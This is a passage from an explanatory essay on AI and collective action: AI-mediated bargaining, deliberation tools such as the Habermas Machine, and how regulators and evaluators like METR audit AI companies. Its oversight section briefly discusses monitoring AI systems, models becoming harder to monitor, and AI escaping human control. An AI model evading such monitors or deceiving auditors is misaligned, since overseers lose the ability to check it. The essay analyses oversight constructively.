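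AI could help more where neighbours suffer similar harm. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that large groups can then reach efficient deals with a polluting factory, because the other residents' reports reveal what any one resident probably suffers. The scheme that is most profitable for the factory pays seriously harmed residents only if everyone reports serious harm, and real residents are unlikely to accept that. But AI could use the same principle to estimate each person's harm from air sensors and medical records. Residents would have to share private data, and the data wouldn't show exactly how much the smell bothers each person.

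Large groups will probably have to give up unanimity, as unions do when a majority accepts a contract for everyone. In the town, the 9,900 healthy residents could then outvote the 100 with asthma and accept 90 dollars each. A fair club would need a rule to prevent this, such as basing payments on medical evidence.

### Negotiators, arbitrators and matchmakers

AI can remove only the obstacles that consist of work, such as drafting contracts and checking that people keep them. Designers could build several kinds of coordination tool to do it.

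A negotiation service could give each party a delegate and have the delegates communicate through a neutral AI mediator. The delegates would return to the parties they represent with a proposal, or with a question when they needed a decision. Both sides could tell the mediator things they wanted to hide from each other, such as a factory's expected profit. The mediator could then find deals that neither side would have dared to suggest, though the parties would still sometimes gain by misleading it.

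Cheap arbitration could make small agreements worth signing. A standard contract clause would send disputes to an AI arbitrator, which would hear evidence from both sides in private and investigate any conflicts between their accounts. It could then release money that the parties had deposited in advance. People could appeal to a human, and auditors would check a sample of rulings. If the factory broke its emissions limit, residents could get compensation within days. If the harm exceeded the deposit, a court would have to make the factory pay the rest. Krier also thinks courts remain essential, since agents cannot seize a company's assets.

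Matchmaking software would help people who could act together but don't know about one another. It would look through what users had posted, searched for or told a chatbot, and notify them when their aims matched. More data would improve the matches, but an employer with access to the same data could find out which workers were thinking of forming a union.

AI could also analyse a group's rules before people adopt them. It might simulate how a charter or voting procedure would work over several years, and warn the group if the rules would let a few early members take control. Those members could use the same software to look for these weaknesses, so it protects a group best when everyone has access to it.

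Some groups with a shared interest already have tools for charging AI companies. Shahidi and colleagues mention Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and lets their owners charge AI crawlers for access. A single blog has little leverage, because an AI company can do without it. Thousands of sites that withheld access together might have more, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

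Companies can also keep transaction costs high on purpose. Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good* that platforms could stop agents from communicating with agents outside their own services. A ride-hailing company, for example, might let drivers' agents accept rides but not contact one another. The drivers would then have no easy way to organise, even with capable agents.

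### What happened when agents traded

Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could coordinate without institutions. Each agent started with one good, had to get a different one, and could take one action per round. Barter worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12, fewer than half got the good they needed. A central planner improved the results only slightly. The agents could also give each other IOUs, but these never developed into money, although the models' answers in conversation indicated that money would help.

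When Imas and Krishnan added an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in a common currency, every agent succeeded. Better models might manage barter in larger groups, but the number of possible pairs grows rapidly, from 28 among 8 agents to about 50 million among 10,000. The experiment suggests that agents need shared institutions as well as intelligence. But the agents traded private goods, so the experiment does not show that an exchange could provide clean air, which residents share whether or not they pay.

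Even choosing an AI agent to negotiate for you can become a collective action problem. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives an invented example in which two parties choose AI agents to negotiate a contract. Both would be better off if both used strong models, but each saves money by choosing a cheap one. One party can also add a price-checking tool that wins it a larger share. These choices leave them with a total value of 7.80 instead of 8.14. If a platform acts as mediator and bans the tool, the total rises to 8.47, but the party that wanted the tool gets slightly less than before. A mediator can therefore increase the total and still favour one side, so people need a say in who sets its rules.

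### Cartels

A club of residents that sets a single price for its consent resembles a cartel, a group of sellers who agree not to undercut one another. The law distinguishes between such groups mainly by who their members are and whom they harm. American antitrust law exempts unions of employees, for example, but self-employed drivers who agree on a minimum fare may be breaking it. A tool that helps lawful groups will usually help unlawful ones too.

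In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it let competing landlords use pooled private data to align their prices.

Easier bargaining may still help the public more than the powerful. The economist Holcombe describes elites as people who can easily bargain over public policy, often in ways that harm everyone else. Five large companies could always negotiate in person, so they gain less from easier bargaining than 10,000 residents do. But AI could also let hundreds of small sellers form cartels that they could never have organised before.

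Confidentiality makes cartels more dangerous. Cartels often break up because members secretly cut their prices or report the others to the authorities. A confidential AI mediator could check every member's prices without revealing them to anyone, so cheating would be harder and fewer employees would know enough to inform on the cartel. Governments could require such services to keep records that a court can open. These records would help expose cartels, but a repressive government could also use them to find its opponents. A narrower rule, which would suit a tenants' union much better than a cartel, would let groups hide their members' names and minimum prices but make them publish the terms they agree on.

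### A ruler who can break promises

Courts can enforce a contract between residents and a factory, but no higher authority can enforce a government's promises. Krier takes this problem from Acemoglu, who uses the term "political Coase theorem" for the idea that political bargaining leads to efficient policies. The theorem fails when those in power cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power later.

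Suppose a government wants to automate its police and civil service. It offers citizens a yearly payment in return for their consent, and their agents negotiate excellent terms. Five years later, the government cuts the payment. The agents notice immediately and can organise a protest within minutes. But the government no longer depends on officials who might have refused its orders, so it can ignore the protest more safely than it could have before automation.

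Krier replies that open negotiations would make broken promises more visible and therefore more politically damaging. He also wants AI to audit public spending and detect corruption. Both would help where voters can still remove a government or judges can still overrule it, but much less against a ruler who doesn't mind being caught.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, found that people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. A government that wants citizens to trust its offer may therefore have to give up some power first, for example by placing shares in automated companies in a trust that it cannot dissolve alone. Citizens could also agree to automation in stages and keep the right to stop it if a payment doesn't arrive. They are most likely to get such terms while the state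 still needs their work and taxes.

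## Does AI-assisted deliberation give citizens power or only a hearing?

Citizens who want to bargain with a government first have to find out what they agree on. They can do this through deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they decide, but it tends to be slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American patients, doctors and officials who took 20 years to agree on a new formula for allocating donated kidneys. Deliberation is also hard to extend to many people. Elections include everyone equally but don't require discussion, and the citizens' assemblies that allow careful discussion leave almost everyone out. AI could help by reading and combining thousands of contributions.

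Deliberation can make a decision more legitimate, meaning that people accept it as rightful. But legitimacy does not give them leverage, because a government may gain it by consulting them even when it is free to ignore the result.

### How the tools work

On Polis, the best-known opinion-mapping system, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that every group accepts.

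Suppose 1,000 residents discuss traffic, and the software finds one group of 700 and another of 300. In the larger group, 90 percent support more parking and 65 percent support a safer school crossing. In the smaller group, 10 percent support more parking and 60 percent support the crossing. Overall, parking has 66 percent support and the crossing has 63.5 percent, so a simple vote would put parking first. If the software instead multiplies the two groups' levels of support, the crossing ranks first, with a score of 0.39 against 0.09 for parking.

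This protects the small group from being outvoted, but it also favours proposals that place little burden on anyone. If the owners of the town's car parks formed a group of their own, a tax on car parks would score badly however many other residents wanted it.

AI can also interview thousands of people at once, ask them to clarify their answers, and sort those answers by theme. Interviews capture reasons that votes leave out, but whoever designs the summary decides which reasons to treat as the same.

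The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes a statement that a whole group might endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Members first write their opinions in private. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Members see the top drafts, rank them themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticism to write new drafts.

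*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences among the drafts instead of asking for them. Suppose three members of a group prefer draft A and two prefer draft B. If the model misjudges one of the three, B wins the simulated election. Members can still choose among the drafts they see, but not one the machine has already discarded. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English, who would then have less say.

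### What the Habermas Machine achieved

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The participants, mostly in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and giving one member of each some training as a mediator. These mediators earned a bonus when the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs who had only a few minutes, so the machine might not do as well against professionals.

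The discussions also raised agreement within groups by about 8 points on average. Agreement here is the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator who hears each person privately, in which case the advantage of AI is mainly that it is fast and cheap.

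The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. Even so, support for the majority's position grew more often than support for the minority's.

The researchers also ran an online assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. But support for the asylum proposal went from a minority to a majority, which would make such a tool valuable to anyone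 who wanted to steer the public, and a government might take less care to keep its own version neutral.

### What agreement leaves out

The assembly reproduced the main results with a more representative sample, but it was part of the same study. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Most published responses have instead questioned whether the study measured the right thing.

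Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that high ratings show only that people liked a statement. Participants may have understood one another's reasons, or the machine may have found wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Flechtner recommends the Deliberative Reason Index, which researchers have used in nineteen citizens' assemblies and similar events. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies before and after the discussion. The index is highest when people who share more considerations also share more policy preferences. A group can therefore score well without agreeing, as long as members who disagree about policies also disagree about the considerations. Nobody has yet used the index to settle which explanation is right for the Habermas Machine.

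Legal and political theorists object to the aim of maximising consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a machine built for this aim may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the goal of discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement that openly describes their disagreement. This is a fair reply, but a system that selects statements for endorsement will still tend to drop demands that much of the group dislikes.

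The participants also never spoke to one another. Private mediation protects shy people from louder ones, but it doesn't build the trust that people need to organise a campaign together afterwards. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tests a design that leaves more of the work to people. An AI asks participants questions about their own opinions and tells them to look up facts themselves. They then discuss the policy directly in groups of three.

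Larger groups bring another problem, because summarizing opinions in stages can lose a minority's demands. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which they couldn't do if a model read all 1,000 opinions at once. But if 20 of the residents used wheelchairs, random seating would spread them over about 18 tables, and most would be the only wheelchair user at their table. Any of the three rounds of summary could then drop a demand for ramps as a minor point.

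*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The effect was stronger among people who were sceptical of AI. A consultation about AI that relies on AI could therefore miss many of the people with the strongest objections.

### Sending a delegate to deliberate

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. An AI delegate could do this for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on a public website built for the purpose. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions without asking the user, write an opinion on their behalf, propose statements for the group and rank those of other agents. The site compares the statements in pairs to find a winner, and updates the result whenever someone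 joins or changes an opinion.

The agents wrote suspiciously similar opinions. Opinions written from an agent's notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. More detailed notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. The agents probably filled gaps in their notes with views that came from the underlying model.

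Users could correct their agent at any time, but only 8 of 91 changed any of its opinions. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked because nothing depended on the result. Correcting the agent's notes also affects only what it writes later, so users would have to find and fix its old opinions by hand, and there are more of these the more discussions it has joined.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. One method produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but they scored about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A method that asked a model to be specific scored between 3 and 4, but one of the two AI judges found its statements much less representative. Vague statements are especially unhelpful to people who want leverage, because an official can accept one without doing anything.

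### A test of leverage

Participants can enjoy a consultation and agree with its summary without gaining any power. Four questions help to tell whether they have leverage:

- Can participants choose the question, or do officials choose it for them?
- Do officials have to act on the result, or at least answer it?
- Can participants enforce that duty, for example in court or at the ballot box?
- Has the result ever gone against the wishes of those in power?

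The last question is a check on the other three. People may never manage to use a formal right, and officials may find an advisory result too embarrassing to ignore. In either case, if officials adopt only what they already wanted, the process has not given anyone leverage.

#### Taiwan

In 2015 vTaiwan, a project that volunteer programmers ran with the government, used Polis to host a discussion about Uber among taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. They found common ground on points such as insurance and fair competition, and the government drew on these in new rules for app-based taxis. Uber had to change how it operated, so the process helped to constrain a powerful company. But the government also wanted rules, and no law obliged it to follow the result.

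Taiwan's official participation site, Join, gives citizens a firmer guarantee, because the responsible ministry must answer any petition that collects 5,000 signatures. Citizens can therefore choose the question, though the ministry may still refuse what they ask for.

#### California

California's programme, Engaged California, began with survivors of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The state invited more than 3,000 of them and, according to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald, more than 900 took part. They rated the importance of ten topics, which gave them some control over the agenda, and later ranked 19 policy options. Their top priorities included burying power lines, upgrading the water supply and speeding up building permits.

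The opinion piece describes the plan as "visibly shaping decisions". The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* lists what officials have done in each area, such as burying some lines, waiving fees and providing over 100 million dollars in mortgage relief. It is hard to tell how much of this the plan caused. The list also includes removing debris within six months, which mostly happened while survivors were still deliberating, and the survivors asked for little that the state would have wanted to refuse.

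The next question came from Governor Gavin Newsom, who ordered officials to ask state employees how to make government more efficient. ACSS's *“Engaged California” Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 employees took part.

In May 2026 California invited all residents to say how AI was affecting them and what the government should do about it. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) promised that the results would "help inform" work under a new executive order on AI. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the report, released on 13 October, found that participants most wanted the state to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for the safe use of AI. The state has promised only that these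 recommendations will help guide policy. According to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026), it also planned live forums with a smaller, representative group for later in the year.

Unions got binding rules on AI about two weeks before the consultation's report appeared. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed laws limiting how AI can be used to dismiss, overrule or monitor workers. Unions have members who vote, money for campaigns and allies in the legislature, and they chose their own demands. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the unions' bills had been under way for months and the consultation may still influence later laws. But it shows that organised groups can win binding rules without waiting for officials to consult them.

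A new law, AB 2103, makes Engaged California permanent from January 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), only the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the governor's Secretary of Government Operations can choose topics. Outside funders may not choose topics or take part. The office that runs the programme must report every year on what participants recommended, whether the government did it and whether it helped. This makes it harder for officials to ignore a recommendation unnoticed. But they don't have to adopt any recommendation or explain why they reject it, and the law gives participants no way to challenge those decisions. The programme also depends on money from the legislature or a state agency, except during an emergency.

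The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, lists no opponents, and the Assembly approved the final version by 79 votes to 0. Legislators would probably have resisted it more if they had expected the programme to force decisions on them, though everyone may have thought it was a good idea.

#### Japan

Team Mirai, a political party that the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in May 2025, uses software to answer voters' questions and collect their suggestions for its programme. During the party's first national campaign, an AI version of Anno gave 24,309 answers online and took 1,350 phone calls, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data*, a set of notes from the party's side. The party also adopted about three times as many proposals as Anno had in an earlier campaign for governor of Tokyo.

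The party's leaders decide which suggestions to adopt, but supporters can vote for someone else if they feel ignored. So far the party has gained support. It won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 in the more powerful lower house in February 2026, when it received 3.97 million votes (Asia Times, 2026).

Those 11 seats give Team Mirai little leverage over the government. The ruling coalition holds 352 of the 465 seats, according to Brookings' *Japan's thunderbolt election*. In an interview for Jiji Press' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested* (2026), Anno acknowledged that the main ruling party has little incentive to make concessions. Adnkronos' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that by July Team Mirai had decided to build a record partly by submitting bills jointly with other parties, and not to expand quickly in the next local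 elections. Its 11 votes could matter a great deal if a future government lacked a majority.

#### Comparing the results

| Process | Who chooses the question | Duty to act or answer | Enforcement | Result against those in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber | Government and volunteers | None in law | None | Against Uber, but not against the government |
| California's fire survivors | The state, with some input from survivors | None | None | No clear case |
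| California on AI | The governor | None | None | None so far |
| Engaged California from 2027 | Legislative leaders and a state official | Yearly report on what happened | None for participants | Too early to tell |
| Team Mirai | The party, with suggestions from the public | None in law | Supporters can vote for another party | No clear case |
| California's unions, for comparison | The unions | The governor must sign or veto bills the legislature passes | Courts, once a bill is law | Limits on employers' use of AI |

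None of the AI-assisted processes passes the whole test. Most give participants a hearing, sometimes a good one, but leave the decision to officials.

### Can a hearing turn into power?

Supporters can reply that the test undervalues informal pressure. Governments often justify ignoring the public by saying that it is divided and any decision would anger half of it. A map that shows two-thirds support in every camp removes this excuse, and opposition parties and journalists can keep asking why nothing has happened. Speed matters too, because a clear public position is much more useful while a law is in draft than two years later. People who discover that most of their neighbours agree with them may be more willing to join a campaign.

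Visible agreement makes it riskier for politicians to ignore the public only if somebody can punish them for it. The argument is therefore good where politicians fear losing the next election, weaker where the government has a large majority, as in Japan, and weaker still where elections no longer decide who governs.

Critics worry that consultation could replace open opposition through strikes, lawsuits and campaigns. An official who has just heard from 10,000 residents can dismiss a protest by 500 as unrepresentative. Activists may also spend their limited time on a platform the government controls. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that faith in technical solutions makes political conflicts look like design problems. In California, the unions' success suggests that open opposition persists alongside consultation. The danger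 would grow if AI made strikes less effective and consultation became the main remaining way to exert influence.

The people who run a consultation can also tilt the result without lying. Suppose about 60 percent of participants would approve each of ten statements about data centres, some calling for strict limits and others for voluntary standards. An official who picks the mildest statement can truthfully report that a majority supports it. Publishing the anonymised contributions and votes would help, because a newspaper or campaign group could then run its own analysis and show what the official summary left out.

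Finally, a government could consult simulated people instead of real ones. Flechtner reviews 1,320 simulated discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as people's, but their initial views were only about a third as diverse. Under the most effective instructions, their score on the Deliberative Reason Index rose by 0.029, compared with 0.099 for people. They did worst on some of the most ethically contested topics, where a real assembly would be most useful. In a small follow-up, agents that played characters based on real participants began with more diverse views, but their scores didn't improve. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may imitate people better.

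A more accurate simulation would not give citizens leverage, however, because simulated citizens cannot vote, sue or go on strike. A government might even use precise predictions of the public's reaction to find the smallest concession that would prevent a revolt.

Governments could give citizens more than a hearing with fairly simple rules. They could let residents put a topic on the agenda by collecting signatures, and require officials, by a fixed date, to accept each recommendation or publish their reasons for rejecting it. A court could enforce the deadline without judging the policy. In California, where voters can already propose and pass laws by ballot, a recommendation with broad support could go to a public vote if the legislature failed to act.

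Participants could also create their own leverage if the platform let them stay in touch. Residents who agreed on a demand could pledge to campaign for it if enough others did too, so that nobody had to start alone. This would work best if an independent body ran the platform, because a government that holds the only list of participants can cut off contact between them at any time.

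## Can AI help regulators and watchdogs check AI-run organisations?

Residents who win a limit on a factory's pollution mostly depend on watchdogs, such as regulators and journalists, to find out whether the factory keeps to it. Watchdogs get much of their information by reading files and talking to insiders, and both are harder when AI does an organisation's work.

### Why oversight falls behind

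Suppose a benefits office employs 500 people who make a million decisions a year, and auditors read a random sample of 10,000 files. An official has secretly ordered the office to stop payments to 200 critics of the government. The auditors have an 87 percent chance of reading at least one of the critics' files. AI then replaces the staff and starts checking small claims that used to go through unexamined, so the office makes ten million decisions a year. If the auditors still read 10,000 files, their chance of reading at least one of the critics' files falls to 18 percent.

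The sample would still measure the office's overall error rate well, because a sample's accuracy barely depends on the total number of decisions. But it would probably miss rare, targeted abuse, which can badly damage people's ability to oppose a government. Ordinary mistakes also spread faster, because a faulty model update can affect every case overnight, months before the next audit, while a careless clerk affects only the cases on one desk.

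The old office also had 500 potential witnesses, some of whom would have seen the order and could have refused it, delayed it or called a journalist. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something much worse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) adds that a small group with advanced AI could develop new weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle.

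The company that built the AI usually can't replace these witnesses. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and staff to investigate for themselves, especially when the work is secret.

### Two designs for an AI auditor

The auditors could use their own AI to read all ten million decisions. AI systems may even be easier to audit than people because, as Forethought notes, they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

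A design called structured transparency compares what an institution tells the public with what its own records show. Such a check might have helped in the case of the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over missing money when the cause was often its faulty accounting software, Horizon. For years the Post Office insisted that nobody could change a branch's accounts remotely, although engineers at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could.

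Under structured transparency, an oversight body investigating the managers' complaints would have requested all internal records about Horizon, including fault reports and access logs. AI would have compared them with the Post Office's public statements and marked each contradiction by type and severity. Investigators would then have checked the most serious contradictions themselves, such as one based on a log entry showing that an engineer had accessed a branch's accounts. They would not have needed to read most of the other records.

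In a more ambitious version, the institution deposits its records in a secure computer system where no person can see the full set. AI checks the records as they arrive, alerts the oversight body to contradictions, and publishes summaries without confidential details. Investigators would no longer have to suspect something before they could start looking.

Confidential monitoring is for two parties that want to check an agreement without revealing their secrets to each other. Suppose an AI company has promised a government to limit the computing power it uses to train a model. The two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads all the company's data, requests anything that seems to be missing, and sends both sides a report. The auditor's operator then deletes the data. The government learns whether the company kept its promise, but not how it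 trains its models.

Both sides have to trust the auditor, so a stronger but much harder-to-build version would run on hardware that can prove which program it is running and that no data leaks out. A company could also give the auditor false records, so the government would want independent evidence to check them against, such as the electricity use of the company's data centres.

| Design | Access it needs | Reliability it needs | Legal power it needs |
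|---|---|---|---|
| Structured transparency on request | Records relevant to one inquiry | Good enough to sort records for human review, which is probably possible now | Power to demand records, which many oversight bodies already have |
| Continuous structured transparency | All records, as the institution creates them | Very few false alarms across huge amounts of data | Probably a new law, since institutions may resist |
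| Confidential monitoring | All of one party's relevant data, for a limited time | Very high, because the other party cannot check the answers | A contract, and a court to enforce it |

### What simpler tools have found

Some watchdogs got results from data analysis and simple AI well before today's language models. In 2016 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* published an investigation based on more than 100,000 disciplinary documents about American doctors. Software picked out the documents that probably concerned sexual misconduct. Reporters then read them and found more than 2,400 doctors whom regulators had disciplined for sexual misconduct with patients.

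The US Securities and Exchange Commission used data analysis to look for companies that had adjusted their accounts to meet profit forecasts. The first two cases, in 2020, ended in penalties of $5 million and $1.5 million.

Competition authorities want to find bid-rigging, in which companies that should compete for a contract secretly agree who will win. Huber and Imhof tested software on Swiss construction tenders that classified more than 80 percent of them correctly (*Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, 2019). When rigging is rare, most of the tenders flagged at that accuracy can still be honest. If 500 of 10,000 tenders are rigged and the software is right 80 percent of the time, it flags 400 rigged tenders and 1,900 honest ones. Investigators can use these flags to decide which tenders to examine, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to fine a company.

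Tax authorities have used AI to check households as well as companies. By 2022, a trial in nine French departments had used it to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. The pools were worth about 10 million euros in tax.

These examples provide little evidence about how well current AI would audit an organisation that itself runs on AI. They also depended on records or photographs that the watchdogs could already get. An AI company's most informative records are private, so the first problem is getting access to them.

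### Access by invitation

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what belongs in those categories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators should therefore see the evidence and report their conclusions.

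In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can learn this way. From August to October, before and just after the new arrangement began, METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR, which accepted no payment, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between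 March 2024 and October 2025.

METR could also compare a public claim with private evidence, which structured transparency is meant to allow. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of the same report, and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

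Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

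The access also had limits. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that the social ties haven't silenced it. In May, for example, four months before Gyges wrote, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise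 it.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners act for a public authority, and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic could end METR's access just when METR found something alarming. Doing so would look bad, which gives some protection, but only while Anthropic cares more about its reputation than about what METR might publish.

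Funding could also become a problem. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It admits that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report. By 15 December, it plans to propose ways governments could support them.

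### Access by law

A British parliamentary committee soon found that access is limited when it depends on a company's consent. In September it asked four AI companies to give evidence, and its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), raised the question of whether safety testing before release should be compulsory. In November it asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

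Byrne's argument is good. Members of Parliament can read a document in private, and confidential monitoring could be a compromise if Anthropic feared leaks. An auditor that both sides trusted could answer the committee's questions, such as whether the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate, without handing over the evidence. But the committee only made a request. Commons committees can formally demand papers, although Parliament has few practical ways to punish anyone who refuses.

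The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is in a stronger position because it can subpoena companies and ask a court to compel them if they refuse. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

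Compelled access also has drawbacks. The FTC needs a legal reason for its questions, here possible unfair or deceptive practices, and some dangerous things an AI company might do are neither unfair nor deceptive. It generally has to keep what it obtains confidential, so the public may see less of it than of METR's findings. Governments can also use such powers to harass a company that has annoyed them. Invited evaluators can ask broader questions and build expertise, but they need a legal right to stay and a way to report serious findings to a regulator without the company's permission.

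A watchdog with complete access still needs a reliable way to interpret what it finds. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting rules that thousands of others have tested and criticised. If AI evaluators work mostly from secret evidence, outside researchers can't find the mistakes in their methods, so comparable standards for AI will be slow to develop.

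### From finding a fault to fixing it

Finding violations does not necessarily stop them. About half of the 2,400 doctors in the Atlanta investigation still had a licence to practise.

A more recent example from software security shows that problems found by AI can go unfixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those may need more time. Most maintainers presumably want to fix their software, whereas a company that profits from breaking a rule has much less reason to act on a report.

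Suppose a regulator has lawyers for 100 cases a year, and AI raises the number of violations it finds from 200 to 2,000. The share it can pursue falls from half to 5 percent. It can choose the worst cases, but a company with a minor violation has little to fear. The regulator could also use AI to prepare cases, but companies would have AI to fight them, and courts would still have to hear each case.

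Automatic penalties would remove this bottleneck, but they can be dangerous. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the Australian government used a crude calculation to claim debts from more than 400,000 people on benefits, mostly without checking whether they owed anything. Courts later found the debts unlawful. Automatic penalties are safer against large organisations, which can afford to appeal, and when the evidence is simple, such as an emissions reading above a limit. A regulator could also make companies correct a fault and prove they have done so, which would shift the extra work to them.

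### When the watchdog uses its target's AI

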